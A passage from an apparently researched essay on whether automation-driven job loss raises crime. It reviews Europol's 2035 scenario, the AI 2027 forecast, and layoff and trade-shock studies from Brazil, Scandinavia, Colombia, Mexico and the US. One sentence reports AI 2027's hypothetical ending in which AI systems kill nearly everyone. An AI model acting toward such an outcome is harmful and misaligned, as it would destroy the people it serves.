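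*Europol Pinpoints When Skynet-Like Human Resistance To AI Could Emerge* (Durden, 2025) reproduces a scene that Europol imagines for 2035. Robots deliver parcels and clean stations at night. In struggling regions, displaced workers chant slogans outside automated warehouses. "Bot-bashing" in city centres ranges from graffiti to arson, and some police officers fear that machines will replace them too. Europol adds that "economic dislocation caused by automation" has helped to increase cybercrime, vandalism and organised theft, which often target robots and their supporting systems.

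Europol does not say who commits these crimes. The displaced workers in the scene only protest, and the thieves could just as well be established gangs. Some journalists linked the crimes to job loss themselves. Tangermann, in *Police Warn of Robot Crime Wave*, wrote that people who had lost their jobs might commit the crimes "just to survive", a motive missing from Europol's scene. Durden paired the scene with a Goldman Sachs estimate that automation could partly or fully displace up to 300 million jobs, but by the end of the article described this as a forecast of 300 million layoffs.

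The scene contains no figures or studies to support the claim that job loss leads to crime. Europol has better evidence on the tools criminals use. Hart (2025), in *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035*, mentions smugglers who already use drones and autonomous vehicles, and drone pilots who advertise their services to criminals online. These examples are good reason to expect criminals to adopt robots, but they aren't evidence of whether a warehouse worker who loses a job to a robot will turn to crime.

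Hart describes the report as foresight more than hard prediction, and a Europol spokesperson told *The Telegraph* that the agency "can't predict the future" but tries to anticipate plausible scenarios. Europol doesn't give the probability or approximate size of a rise in crime, as a forecast would, so even a very small increase in 2035 would match the scene.

Martim Brandão, a roboticist at King's College London, told Hart that he found it plausible that criminals would hack home robots to spy on or blackmail people, since similar incidents had already occurred. He was less confident about violent reactions to automation, because he knew of no evidence for them. People have attacked driverless cars, but the attackers had not necessarily lost jobs to machines. Brandão worried more about police and intelligence agencies exploiting robots than about terrorists doing so. Giovanni Luca Masala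 of the University of Kent pointed out that the spread of robots depends on cost, demand and mass production as well as on technology. Denis Niezgoda, an executive at the warehouse robot maker Locus Robotics, went further and said, "I simply don't believe that robots will erase work", though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

A simpler explanation for crime against robots, which none of these critics raised with the journalists, is that delivery and cleaning robots would put expensive equipment on the streets at night with nobody beside it. In routine activity theory, that means many more suitable targets without a capable guardian. If Europe were full of robots, thefts from them would probably rise even with zero unemployment, just as thefts from cars rose after cars were introduced. To blame unemployment, researchers would have to show that such thefts grew faster than the number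 of robots, or that people who had lost jobs to machines were unusually common among the thieves.

### Predictions with dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities. They presented it as their best guess, so it is closer to a forecast than Europol's scene. In the scenario, by late 2026 AI has begun to take some jobs and create others, junior software engineers are struggling to find work, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. By the middle of 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers.

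The scenario includes serious crimes, but displaced workers don't commit them. Chinese spies steal an American company's most advanced AI model, and in one of the two endings AI systems kill nearly everyone. In both endings, governments provide generously for people who have lost their jobs. In the happier one, a basic income ends poverty and cities become clean and safe by 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore expect unemployment and protest but no resulting crime wave. Because support arrives along with the job losses, the scenario doesn't show what would happen if it came late or not at all.

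The official US unemployment rate could miss some of the job loss these stories predict. It counts people without jobs only if they are available for work and have either looked for it recently or been temporarily laid off. Jacob and his neighbours in *Manna* have no way to look for work, so statisticians would leave most of them out, and their America could report almost full employment. The share of all adults who have a job would be a safer test of mass technological unemployment.

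| Work | Prediction | Date | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manna* | Robots that can see replace most low-paid service workers | About 2050, judging by the characters' memories | Service employment holds up where capable robots are cheap and common |
| *Detroit: Become Human* | US unemployment reaches 37.3 percent | October 2038 | The rate is far lower, and most adults have jobs |
| *Detroit: Become Human* | Losing jobs to machines increases drug use | 2038 | Displaced workers use drugs no more than similar people who kept their jobs |
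| *Burn-In* | Automation drives some displaced people to political violence | None | Displaced workers are no likelier than similar workers to join violent groups |
| *The Unmanned Future(s)* | Economic dislocation adds to cybercrime, vandalism and organised theft | 2035 | Crimes against robots grow only as fast as the number of robots, and few offenders have lost jobs to machines |
| *AI 2027* | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | No protest of that size takes place by the end of the year |
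| *AI 2027* | Companies almost stop hiring new programmers | Mid-2027 | Hiring continues near its earlier level |
| *AI 2027*, happier ending | Cities become safe while AI does most of the work and a basic income ends poverty | 2029 | Crime rises even though people without jobs have secure incomes |

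## Do people who lose their jobs commit more crime?

Each year, about 0.4 percent of Brazilian men who keep a formal job are prosecuted for a crime, compared with up to 1 percent of men aged 18 to 20 who lose one, according to Britto and colleagues. The gap doesn't prove that losing a job leads to crime. A man who drinks heavily or steals from his employer is more likely both to lose his job and to be prosecuted, and he might have been prosecuted even if he had kept the job. Bennett and Ouazad (2016), in *Job Displacement and Crime*, found that Danish men who became unemployed had already been committing more crimes beforehand. Crime can also cause unemployment, as when someone loses a job because of an arrest.

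### Why researchers study mass layoffs

To get around this problem, economists study firms that cut a large part of their staff at once, usually 30 percent or more. When a factory lays people off because it lost its main customer, the workers' own behavior didn't cause the layoffs, so researchers can compare them with similar workers at firms that had no mass layoff.

The two groups can start with different crime rates, because researchers measure how much the gap between them changes, a method called difference-in-differences. One example is *Job Displacement and Crime* (Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, 2019), a Norwegian study with the same title as the Danish one. Adjusted for age and calendar year, the share of men police charged each year was already 0.44 percentage points higher among those who would later lose their jobs than in the comparison group. In the year of the layoff, the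 gap was 0.82 points. Rege and colleagues attribute the 0.38-point increase to the layoff.

This assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the layoff. Nobody can observe that directly, but the assumption would look doubtful if displaced workers' crime had been rising for years beforehand. Researchers found no such rise in Brazil, Denmark or Medellín, Colombia. In Norway, the gap held steady until the year before the layoff, when it began to widen.

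When a firm dismisses a third of its staff, managers may choose the troublemakers, whereas a closure removes everyone. Rege and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with workplaces that had lost more than 90 percent of their staff, and the rise in the odds of a criminal charge fell only from 20 percent to 18 percent. Britto and colleagues also tested closures and, separately, compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with workers at similar firms. Neither test changed their conclusion.

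None of these studies separates layoffs caused by machines from other layoffs. In a 2018 draft of their Danish research, Bennett and Ouazad traced a significant share of the layoffs to growing imports and the Nordic financial crisis. A worker loses wages whether the cause is a robot or a cheaper foreign product, but automation may also have eliminated the next job the worker would have applied for.

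### More than a million layoffs in Brazil

Britto and colleagues linked the employment records of Brazilian men to criminal court cases from 2009 to 2017. The court files identified defendants only by name, so the researchers included only men whose full name was unique in the country. About half of Brazilian adults have a unique full name, because most Brazilians have several surnames. The researchers studied men aged 20 to 50 who lost full-time private-sector jobs between 2012 and 2014, when a firm with at least 15 workers dismissed a third or more of its workforce within a year. They paired each man with one who kept his job that year and had the same age, wage band, length of service, state and broad industry, at a firm of similar size.

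Before the layoffs, 0.52 percent of the displaced men were prosecuted each year. Losing the job added 0.12 percentage points, an increase of 23 percent. The effect lasted at least four years, when the data end. Formal earnings were then still 26 percent below what they would have been without the layoff. First prosecutions peaked in the year after the layoff and then became less common, while the effect on repeat prosecutions grew. Britto and colleagues conclude that job loss starts some men on criminal careers, so help needs to come quickly.

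Economically motivated crime rose by 43 percent, violent crime by 17 percent and other offences by 18 percent. Robbery nearly doubled, and homicide rose by 32 percent. The researchers counted robbery as an economic crime, along with fraud and drug trafficking. The rise in violent crime would probably look larger under the US definition, which includes robbery. The researchers had to leave out sexual offences and domestic violence because judges often seal those cases, so they couldn't determine whether job loss leads to the kind of violence at home that *Detroit: Become Human* depicts.

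Prosecutions of unemployed men are unlikely to have risen only because the police pay them more attention. Britto and colleagues tested this by looking only at people caught in the act, where officers and prosecutors have less discretion. Those prosecutions rose by 134 percent, far more than prosecutions as a whole, partly because robbers and drug dealers, whose numbers rose most, are often caught that way.

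The Brazilian study's detailed results suggest that job loss raises crime among most workers, though more among the young and those with little time in the job. Its summary attributes the effect "entirely" to those two groups. Britto and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits people into groups to find where an effect is larger or smaller. It predicted some rise in crime for 98 percent of the workers, from 7 percent in the least affected tenth to 68 percent in the most affected tenth. The more affected half were 29 years old on average and had spent 13 months in the job, while the rest averaged 33 years old and 24 months in the job. Both halves had about ten years of schooling and earned similar wages. The local homicide rate made little difference.

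The yearly prosecution rate also rose among sons living with a parent who lost a job, from 1.06 percent to about 1.25 percent, an 18 percent increase. These sons were 22 years old on average. The estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and it comes from a welfare register that covers mainly poorer households. Britto and colleagues found no clear change among displaced workers' brothers or the male partners of displaced women.

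### Norway, Denmark and Medellín

Rege and colleagues studied 361,385 Norwegian men aged 18 to 40 who had been at the same workplace for at least two years. Police charges against those who were laid off rose by about 20 percent in the year of the layoff, and the effect then faded. When the researchers compared each man with his own earlier record, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero after four years. Most of the laid-off men had found work again by then. The layoffs cut full-time employment by 33 percentage points at the end of the first year, but by only 6 points two years later.

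The extra offenders in Norway were more likely to be speeding or drunk drivers than thieves. Property crime rose by the largest percentage, about 60 percent, but so few of these men stole to begin with that this added only 5 offenders per 10,000 men. Serious traffic offences rose by 17 percent, which added 15 per 10,000. Alcohol and drug offences, including drink-driving, added 12, and violence added 4.

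Bennett and Ouazad followed 102,376 Danish men who were at least 30 years old and had worked for the same firm for at least three years. They counted offences that led to a conviction, using the date of the crime so that they would not attribute earlier offences to a layoff. Losing a job between 1990 and 1994 raised the yearly rate of these offences by 0.52 percentage points. They describe an effect of this size as a 26 percent increase relative to the average for all men in the same age group. Displaced workers had a lower rate before their layoffs, 1.33 percent, so their own rate rose by 39 percent. Other researchers have calculated a rise of 32 percent from the published article, *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2020), where the estimate is somewhat different.

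Most of the Danish increase was property crime, chiefly theft, and that effect was still present seven years later. There was no discernible effect on violence, but a moderate rise could have gone undetected because violent offences are rare and only about 1 percent of the men lost their jobs in a mass layoff each year. Unlike in Brazil, the effect varied with education. Bennett and Ouazad report no increase among university graduates in their own summary of the research. The effect was about three times as large for single men, perhaps because a partner's income helps to pay the bills, although Britto and colleagues found no such protection among Brazilian couples.

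*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2021) linked arrests to the employment records of 457,096 men and women in Medellín. The study counted only first arrests, since time in prison affects a person's chance of another. After mass layoffs in 2010, the arrest rate rose by 47 percent in the same year and 35 percent in the next. Nearly all of the increase was among men, especially those under 26, and property crime rose more sharply than violent crime. Relatives in the same household were also more likely to be arrested, though the effect was about half as large. Sons were more likely to be arrested when their father lost his job, but not when their mother lost hers.

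The Colombian estimate may be too low. Khanna and colleagues define displaced workers as everyone at a firm that cut at least 30 percent of its staff, which seems to include people who kept their jobs. If those people's behaviour didn't change, the effect on the workers who lost their jobs must have been larger than the estimate.

Job loss did not consistently raise crime more in places where the unemployed get less help. For every 10 percent fall in earnings, crime rose by about 6 percent in both Brazil and Denmark, although Denmark has a far more generous welfare state. In Medellín it rose by 21 percent. These comparisons are rough because the Brazilian figure averages four years while the others cover the first year or so, and because none of the Latin American earnings figures include informal work.

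### How many displaced workers break the law?

| Place and study | What counts as a crime | Usual number per 10,000 workers a year | Extra after job loss | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Britto and colleagues | A criminal case in court | 52 | 12 a year, averaged over four years | 23 percent |
| Norway, Rege and colleagues | A police charge | 196 | 38 in the year of the layoff | About 20 percent |
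| Denmark, Bennett and Ouazad, 2016 version | An offence that led to a conviction | 133 | 52 in the year of the layoff | 39 percent |
| Medellín, Khanna and colleagues | A first arrest | 15 | 7 in the year of the layoff | 47 percent |

These rates are useful for judging the size of the effect within each place, but not for comparing the places, because they count different offences and different people. The Norwegian rate is thirteen times the rate in Medellín, even though Medellín had one of the highest homicide rates in the world. The Norwegian rate covers only men of 40 or under, and serious traffic offences make up nearly half of it. The Medellín rate includes women and older workers and leaves out repeat arrests.

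In all four, the great majority of displaced workers had no recorded trouble with the law. Of every 10,000 Brazilian men who lost their jobs, about 64 faced prosecution in a year instead of 52. The true numbers are higher, because almost half of the court records did not name the defendant. Britto and colleagues estimate that the rates would roughly double with complete records, to about 102 before the layoff and 125 after it.

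Many offenders also never reach court. If only one in ten did, a figure chosen purely for illustration, about 1,250 of the 10,000 displaced men would commit a crime in a year, about 235 of them because of the layoff. That would be serious harm, but seven in eight of the men would still have broken no law, and the layoff would have changed the behaviour of about one in 43.

The same percentage increase in crime means many more crimes among people who were already likely to offend. Khanna and colleagues compare their results from Medellín with the economist Evan Rose's study of former prisoners in Washington State. Job loss raised arrests by about half in both places. That meant 7 more people arrested per 10,000 in Medellín, where the starting rate was tiny, and 231 more per 10,000 among the former prisoners. Machines would therefore cause far less crime if they replaced workers at random than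 if they mostly replaced people with criminal records, who often have to take whatever work they can get.

Rege and colleagues also estimated that if 50,000 Norwegian men under 40 lose their jobs in a year, police charge about 800 more people annually because of recent layoffs. That is roughly 1 percent of everyone charged in the country.

The same calculation can be applied to the mass layoffs of near-future fiction. Norway had about 500,000 male workers under 40. If all of them lost their jobs at once and reacted as the displaced men in the study did, police would charge some 1,900 more people in the first year, an increase of a little over 2 percent. The real increase would surely be larger, because the men in the study could look for work in one of the strongest job markets in Europe, while these men would find few jobs. But crime would reach the level of Judge Dredd's city only if people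 reacted far more strongly than in any of these studies, or if something besides individual layoffs also caused crime.

### Is it money, free time or distress?

Rege and colleagues used the date of each offence to test why displaced workers commit crimes. If the reason is that they have nothing to do, offences should increase mostly from Monday to Friday, when they would otherwise have been at work. Alcohol, drug and traffic offences followed this pattern. Property crime rose about as much at weekends as on weekdays, so the researchers attribute it to lost earnings rather than idleness.

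The test is less conclusive for other crimes. Rege and colleagues acknowledge that displaced workers may commit more traffic offences on weekdays because their new jobs are farther away. Violence rose only slightly more on weekdays than at weekends, but the estimates are imprecise, and violent people may find victims more easily at weekends.

Britto and colleagues reject free time as an important cause because men who qualified for unemployment benefits had more of it but committed fewer crimes. But a benefit gives someone money as well as time, so the comparison shows only that the money mattered more, and the time may still have had some effect. The comparison also covers all crimes together, so a larger fall in robbery could hide a small rise in drink-driving. The Brazilian and Norwegian findings are therefore easier to reconcile than the studies' conclusions suggest.

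The sons' offending is better evidence that a shortage of money leads to crime. Their own employment did not change when a parent lost a job, so they had no more free time than before and just as much to lose by offending, but their household's income did change. The parent's distress could also have affected them, however. For example, a son may start fighting because his father has started drinking.

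The pattern by age and length of service also fits a liquidity constraint, because young and recently hired workers tend to have less in savings. In Brazil they also receive less severance pay, since a dismissed worker gets about 1.4 months' wages for each year in the job. But young men also commit more crime than older men for many reasons unrelated to savings. Low earners, surprisingly, were no more likely than others to turn to crime, perhaps because benefits replace all of a minimum-wage worker's pay but only about two-thirds of a higher earner's.

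Khanna and colleagues studied the effect of money by comparing workers with different access to credit. Arrests rose by 63 percent among workers who had no consumer credit before the layoffs. Because such workers differ from others in many ways, the researchers also used a banking reform that allowed several finance companies and a retail chain to become banks. These banks opened 19 branches in Medellín, and people who happened to live nearby could borrow more easily. After the branches opened, job loss increased arrests less, and possibly not at all, among people with better access to credit.

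The direction of that result is believable, but its size is not. People who lived a kilometre closer to a new branch had only about 25,000 pesos more credit, or roughly $13 at the time. A loan that small could hardly keep many people from crime, and the researchers had to extrapolate from this small difference in borrowing to much larger ones.

In Norway, the odds of a property charge were already up by about 50 percent, and those of a violence charge by about 20 percent, in the year before men lost their jobs. Lost income and extra free time can't easily explain this, because the men still had their wages and working hours. Norwegian employers usually have to give at least three months' notice, so many of the men would have known about the layoff in advance, and fear or anger may have affected them before the loss of pay did. Some may also have lost their jobs because of the charges. When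 Rege and colleagues dropped everyone charged in that earlier year, the effect on crime in the year of the layoff fell from 20 percent to 16 percent, which suggests that charges leading to job loss explain at most part of the link.

Brazilian data also show signs of distress. After mass layoffs, charges of failing to obey an official rose by 44 percent and homicides with no other charge attached rose by 28 percent. Such homicides are less likely to be part of a robbery or drug deal. Britto and colleagues had no measure of the men's mental health, so they infer distress from the fact that these crimes bring no obvious profit. That inference is reasonable for some offences, but a killing over a drug debt may also reach court with no other charge.

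Keeping people busy may reduce theft as well as drunkenness. In *The effect of active labour market policies on crime*, Fallesen, Geerdsen and colleagues (2018) studied a Danish programme for unemployed men who had no unemployment insurance. Crime fell, mainly because the men committed fewer property offences. Higher earnings could not explain the fall, and Fallesen and colleagues attribute it to participation in the programme itself. This seems to conflict with the Norwegian finding that theft did not depend on the day of the week, but the Norwegians had all held a steady job for at least two years, and the uninsured Danes probably had less to fall back on and fewer fixed routines. If the Danish result holds more widely, the pointless road repairs in *Player Piano* might have kept some of Vonnegut's men from committing crimes, even though the work humiliated them.

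## Do places that lose jobs see more crime?

When a factory closes, crime may rise among people who never worked there. For example, a laid-off machinist may take a warehouse job that would have gone to a younger applicant, who then stays out of work. The council may collect less tax and close a youth club, and a local gang may find it easier to recruit. Studies that follow laid-off workers miss nearly all of this. They compare these workers with people who kept their jobs, often in the same region, so they may also miss increases in crime shared by both groups. Studies of whole towns, counties or states include everyone's offences but don't show who committed them.

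Cause and effect are also harder to separate in regional studies, because a town's crime rate can drive employers away, whereas one worker's thefts rarely close a factory. If shops leave a district because of robberies, unemployment and crime rise together even if nobody who lost a job has broken the law. Gould, Weinberg and Mustard (2002), in *Crime Rates and Local Labor Market Opportunities in the United States*, point out that the error could go the other way for wages, since firms in dangerous areas may have to pay more to attract staff. As a first precaution, they compared crime in each county with pay and unemployment across the whole state, because a firm escaping crime will usually move to a neighboring county in the same state.

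### A furniture town and a food town

A more thorough remedy is the shift-share instrument, which isolates outside shocks by combining a place's earlier industry mix with industry changes that arose elsewhere. Imagine two towns, Ashby and Corley, with 10,000 workers each. In Ashby 3,000 of them make furniture. In Corley only 500 do, and most of the rest process food. Over the next ten years, cheap imports wipe out 40 percent of furniture jobs in the rest of the country, while food processing holds steady. If local factories did as badly as the national average for their industry, Ashby would lose 1,200 jobs, or 12 percent of its total, and Corley would lose 200, or 2 percent. In general,

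predicted change in jobs = sum over all industries of (industry's earlier share of local jobs × percentage change in that industry elsewhere)

If a department store leaves Corley because of shoplifting, employment there falls, but the predicted loss stays at 2 percent because the formula uses nothing that happened in Corley after the starting date. A researcher who compares crime with predicted losses therefore won't mistake the store's departure for the cause of the shoplifting.

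The last step restates the result in terms of actual job losses instead of predicted ones. Suppose that across several hundred towns, each extra 10 points of predicted loss goes with 8 percent more burglary but only 5 points of actual loss, because some people find other work nearby. Dividing 8 by 5 gives 1.6 percent more burglary for each point of employment a town actually loses.

This comparison works only if crime in furniture towns and food towns would have followed the same path without the imports, and if the decline of furniture affects crime only through local jobs. The second condition rarely holds exactly, because a closed factory also stops paying local tax, and house prices around it may fall. The estimate is still useful, but it measures the effect of the whole local slump rather than of unemployment alone.

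Gould and colleagues used national changes in the kinds of people each industry employs, as well as each industry's growth and decline, which brings their study closer to automation. If new technology leads carmakers to hire fewer unskilled men, Michigan loses more of those jobs than California does.

### One more point of unemployment

In *Identifying the Effect of Unemployment on Crime*, Raphael and Winter-Ebmer (2001) looked for job losses with causes unrelated to local conditions. They used changes in federal military contracts and oil price shocks, which hurt some states more than others. They found clear increases in property crime but much weaker evidence of an effect on violence.

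*Does Unemployment Increase Crime?* (Lin, 2008) used the exchange rate to study how unemployment affects crime. When the dollar rises, imports become cheaper and American factories lose orders, so states with a lot of manufacturing suffer most. The table shows the percentage change in recorded crime associated with a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment. Gould and colleagues measured unemployment among men without a college education, while Lin measured it among all workers.

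| Study | Places and years | Method | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues | 705 US counties, 1979–1997 | Changes over time | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Gould and colleagues | 371 US counties, 1979–1995 | Same, allowing for arrest rates and police numbers | 1.3 | No clear effect |
| Lin | 49 US states, 1974–2000 | Changes over time | 1.8 | No clear effect |
| Lin | 49 US states, 1974–2000 | Exchange-rate and related instruments | 4 | No clear effect |

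These figures give the percentage change in crime for each one-percentage-point rise in unemployment, although Lin calls them elasticities. Unemployment averaged 6.3 percent in the data, so a one-point rise is an increase of about 16 percent, and the 4 percent figure corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.25.

The instruments more than double the estimate, and Lin (2007), an earlier version of the same paper, lists reasons why a simple comparison might give too low a figure. One is reverse causation, which looks mistaken, because a simple comparison should exaggerate the effect of unemployment if crime drives employers away. Two of Lin's other reasons are better. Errors in measuring unemployment make its relation to crime look weaker, and people may buy less alcohol in a recession, which would hide part of the harm. Lin also suggests that the exchange rate singles out factory workers who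 lose their jobs to foreign competition. In that case, the 4 percent figure is more an estimate for a different group, one that resembles the people industrial robots replace, than a correction of the lower figure.

In the long run, wages may affect crime more than unemployment does. Gould and colleagues found that a 10 percent fall in the weekly pay of men without a college education was associated with 5.4 percent more property crime and 10.8 percent more violent crime. With the shift-share instrument, both figures more than doubled but became much less precise. Between 1979 and 1997, these men's pay fell by 20 percent, while their unemployment rate ended where it started. After adjustment for changes in age, sex and race, lower pay therefore accounts for about half or more of the rise in crime over the period, and unemployment accounts for none of it. Automation could thus raise crime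 without raising unemployment, for example if machinists move from factories to badly paid shop jobs.

It is odd that lower pay should increase violence more than theft, but Gould and colleagues offer a partial explanation. US police statistics list only the most serious offence in each incident, so a theft that ends in a beating is recorded as an assault. The finding on violence is also less secure than the one on theft. The economists Mocan and Unel isolated changes in unskilled pay caused by new technology, which is closer still to automation. In state data, a 10 percent fall in pay raised property crime by about 10 percent and had no effect on violence. Falls in pay also changed crime more than rises did, so a later recovery in wages might not fully reverse the increase in crime.

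Gould and colleagues found that crime rose when average income in a state rose, presumably because there was more to steal. If automation made a state richer while cutting pay at the bottom, these estimates imply that both changes would increase crime.

All these effects are far larger than the studies of individual layoffs would predict. In a US county of 100,000 people, about half are in the labour force, so a one-point rise in unemployment means 500 more unemployed people. At the crime rates of Lin's period, police there would record about 4,400 property crimes a year, and a rise of 1.8 to 4 percent would add 79 to 176. If one in six led to an arrest, that would be about 260 to 590 extra arrests for every 10,000 extra unemployed people. The layoff studies found between 7 and 52 extra offenders per 10,000 workers, and the study of former prisoners found 231.

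The countries and measures differ, and police may arrest the same person several times, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Much of the extra crime probably comes from people who never had a steady job to lose in a mass layoff, such as former prisoners and young people nobody has hired.

### Imports as a stand-in for machines

Import competition is a closer parallel to automation than an ordinary recession, after which factories rehire. It removes particular jobs for good and does most harm in towns that specialised in them. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2011) measured how exposed each part of the United States was to Chinese imports, based on its industries. To isolate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used Chinese sales to other rich countries. In the exposed areas, unemployment rose, wages fell, and more people stopped looking for work.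 They conservatively estimate that the imports explain a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Liang and colleagues apply the same method to robots, using robot adoption in European factories.

Crime rose in the exposed areas too. In *Chinese import competition, crime, and government transfers in US*, Che, Xu and Zhang (2018) found that a one standard deviation increase in exposure, roughly how far a typical county is from the average, caused 256 more property crimes and 32 more violent crimes in a county. These counts are hard to judge because counties range from under a hundred people to ten million. An average county of about 90,000 people would have had around 4,500 recorded crimes a year, which would make the increase about 6 percent. But in an earlier version, *The China Syndrome in US*, the estimates were 26.5 and 2.1, so the size of the effect is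 much less certain than its direction.

Deiana, who also studied Chinese imports and American crime, reports that a "one per cent" increase in the unemployment rate raised total crime by almost 1 percent. That effect is about four times what Lin found for property crime if "per cent" is taken literally, but smaller than Lin's if it means a percentage point.

Brazil opened its economy to foreign competition in the first half of the 1990s, and some regions lost far more tariff protection than others. The economists Rafael Dix-Carneiro, Rodrigo Soares and Gabriel Ulyssea studied the effect on homicide. According to the American Economic Association's *A shock to civility* (2018), killings in the harder-hit regions rose relative to the national average, kept rising for eight years after the reform ended in 1995, and then receded. A study that stopped after two or three years would have missed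 most of this. The economists attribute the rise mainly to the weaker job market. However, the reform also affected public spending, and much of the regional difference was between farming and manufacturing areas, so the Brazilian figures are not a clean test of how factory job losses affect crime.

### Lookouts and turf wars in Mexico

Mexico is a better place to test this. *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2018) covers about 520 urban municipalities whose factories competed with China for American customers. When manufacturing employment fell by one standard deviation, which between 2007 and 2010 was about 5 jobs for every 100 workers outside farming, the yearly rate of drug-related homicides rose by 5.4 per 100,000 people. The average increase over those years was 15 per 100,000. Dell and colleagues calculate that the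 increase in these killings would have been about 27 percent smaller if Chinese exports to the United States had not grown.

The figure of 5.4 narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it is an average across very different places. Job loss had no effect on homicide in the roughly one quarter of municipalities that had no drug trade at the start. Where a major trafficking organisation was present, the same loss of jobs added 30 drug-related homicides per 100,000. The margin of error on that estimate runs from about 3 to 57, so the difference between the two groups is more certain than the figure of 30.

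Dell and colleagues explain the contrast by what traffickers need from local people. Lookouts, who watch for police and rivals, are the traffickers' largest group of employees. They have to know the neighbourhood and blend into it, so traffickers can't easily bring them in from elsewhere. When a factory closes, lookouts become cheaper to hire, the smuggling route through town becomes more profitable, and rival groups fight over it. Most of the victims are traffickers killed by other traffickers. Job losses can therefore contribute to a rise in murder even when displaced workers work only as lookouts.

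Other findings fit this account. Where traffickers were already present, job loss also led to larger seizures of cocaine, whose trafficking needs many lookouts. Seizures of other drugs, mostly marijuana, fell in places with any drug trade, perhaps because gangs moved their people to cocaine, which is more valuable. The effect on killings was more than twice as large when the lost jobs were the kind that men under 30 with little schooling usually held, though that estimate is imprecise.

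The researchers also tried to rule out rival explanations. If jobless people were buying more drugs, violence should also have risen in towns without major traffickers, and cheap marijuana should have gained on cocaine. Neither happened. Municipalities raise only 10 percent of their budgets from local taxes, so a factory closure shouldn't force them to cut many police officers. Job losses after 2007 also had no consistent relation to changes in homicide over the previous 15 years, so the municipalities that lost jobs had not already been on a different path.

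Cyberpunk is closer to this than Becker's thief, who acts alone. In *Neuromancer*, people are hired to commit crimes, and the Mexican evidence suggests that the effect of job loss on crime depends heavily on whether anyone is hiring for criminal work.

### Why murder in Mexico and theft in the United States?

The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The Mexican study measures killings and drug seizures, and the Brazilian findings are about homicide, so neither shows whether theft also rose. In the United States, Che and colleagues stress that property crime rose much more than violent crime, but they are comparing numbers of offences. American police recorded about seven property crimes for every violent one in 1997, and the study found eight extra property crimes for every extra violent one. In percentage terms, violent crime may have risen nearly as much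 as property crime.

A real difference probably remains, because Lin found that unemployment had little effect on violence, and trafficking organisations are the best explanation for it. Organised crime may have more influence on how many people die than on how many turn to crime. That would be consistent with Britto and colleagues' study of Brazilian layoffs, in which the local homicide rate hardly changed how many displaced men were later prosecuted. Recruits to one side of a drug war help make it worthwhile to kill for control of a route, whereas recruits to a burglary crew add to thefts. The risk of punishment was also low in Mexico. At the height of the drug war, police cleared only 20 percent of homicides, and as few as 4 percent in the most violent states.

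Traffickers can also become more violent for reasons other than job loss. In *NAFTA and Drug-Related Violence in Mexico*, Hornung, Hidalgo and Selaya compared municipalities on and off the likely smuggling routes to the US border after the free trade agreement of 1994. Homicides on the routes rose by 2.1 per 100,000, or 26 percent, according to the version quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026). Changes in legal earnings do not explain the increase. Hornung and colleagues argue that open borders made smuggling more profitable and that cartels fought over the profits. Imports and trade deals can therefore raise violence in a way that factory robots do not.

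Cuts in policing are a weaker explanation. A summary by the labour economics institute IZA compares places in the United States at the upper and lower quartiles of exposure to Chinese imports, a difference of $1,000 in imports per worker. Relative to the less exposed places, local spending per person in the more exposed places fell by 7.7 percent on welfare, 6.8 percent on public housing and 0.9 percent on education, but spending on public safety did not change. Theft there was therefore not a result of smaller police budgets, although people who had lost work also lost some local help. In Brazil, where public spending changed along with the job market, weaker services remain a possible cause of the killings.

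Government payments may make more difference. *The China Syndrome in US* reports that the effect of imports on crime disappeared in counties with high government transfers. But those counties may differ in other ways. For example, a county can receive a lot of public money because it has many pensioners, who commit few crimes anywhere. Autor and colleagues also found that unemployment, disability, retirement and healthcare benefits all rose sharply in areas exposed to imports, so the payments themselves respond to the damage. Dell and colleagues think a stronger safety net would make it harder for Mexican traffickers to recruit, but they didn't test this.

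### When every town loses jobs at once

In a shift-share study, a hundred towns that all make furniture may provide little more evidence than one. They all receive the same shock, and anything else that happens to furniture towns in those years will look like an effect of imports. Extending the Mexican study by one year, from 2010 to 2011, cut the relation between predicted competition and job loss by about two-thirds, largely because exports from a single industry, computers, recovered. Dell and colleagues got broadly similar results with other measures of competition and with a test that relies less on the usual margins of error. The relation between lost jobs and homicide also appears in 1998–2003, when different towns were losing work and murder was falling. That makes a coincidence less likely, but few other studies of crime have been able to check their results against a second wave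 of losses.

A deeper limitation is that comparing Ashby with Corley shows only how much worse Ashby did. Anything that helped or harmed both towns equally cancels out, so if machines took the same share of jobs in every town in the country, a shift-share study would find no effect on crime, however much crime rose. The economist James Heckman raises this limitation about employment in *The Real Story of the China Shock*. Cheap imports also lowered costs for American firms and shoppers, who then spent more on other things. Counting these wider effects, Heckman estimates an average net employment gain of 1.27 percent in each exposed region, while accepting that many factory workers suffered. Even if that is right, crime could still have risen in the towns that did worst.

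## Have industrial robots raised crime?

Between 1990 and 2007, each new industrial robot in an American local labour market went with a loss of about 5.6 jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated this in *Robots and Jobs* by comparing commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The loss per robot is presumably this large because a robot can work every shift, and because when welders lose their pay, the shops and cafes they used lose staff as well.

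Import competition is unlikely to explain the result, because exposure to robots was only weakly related to exposure to Chinese and Mexican imports. The zones that later received the most robots also had not been falling behind before 1990.

### Arrests in American counties

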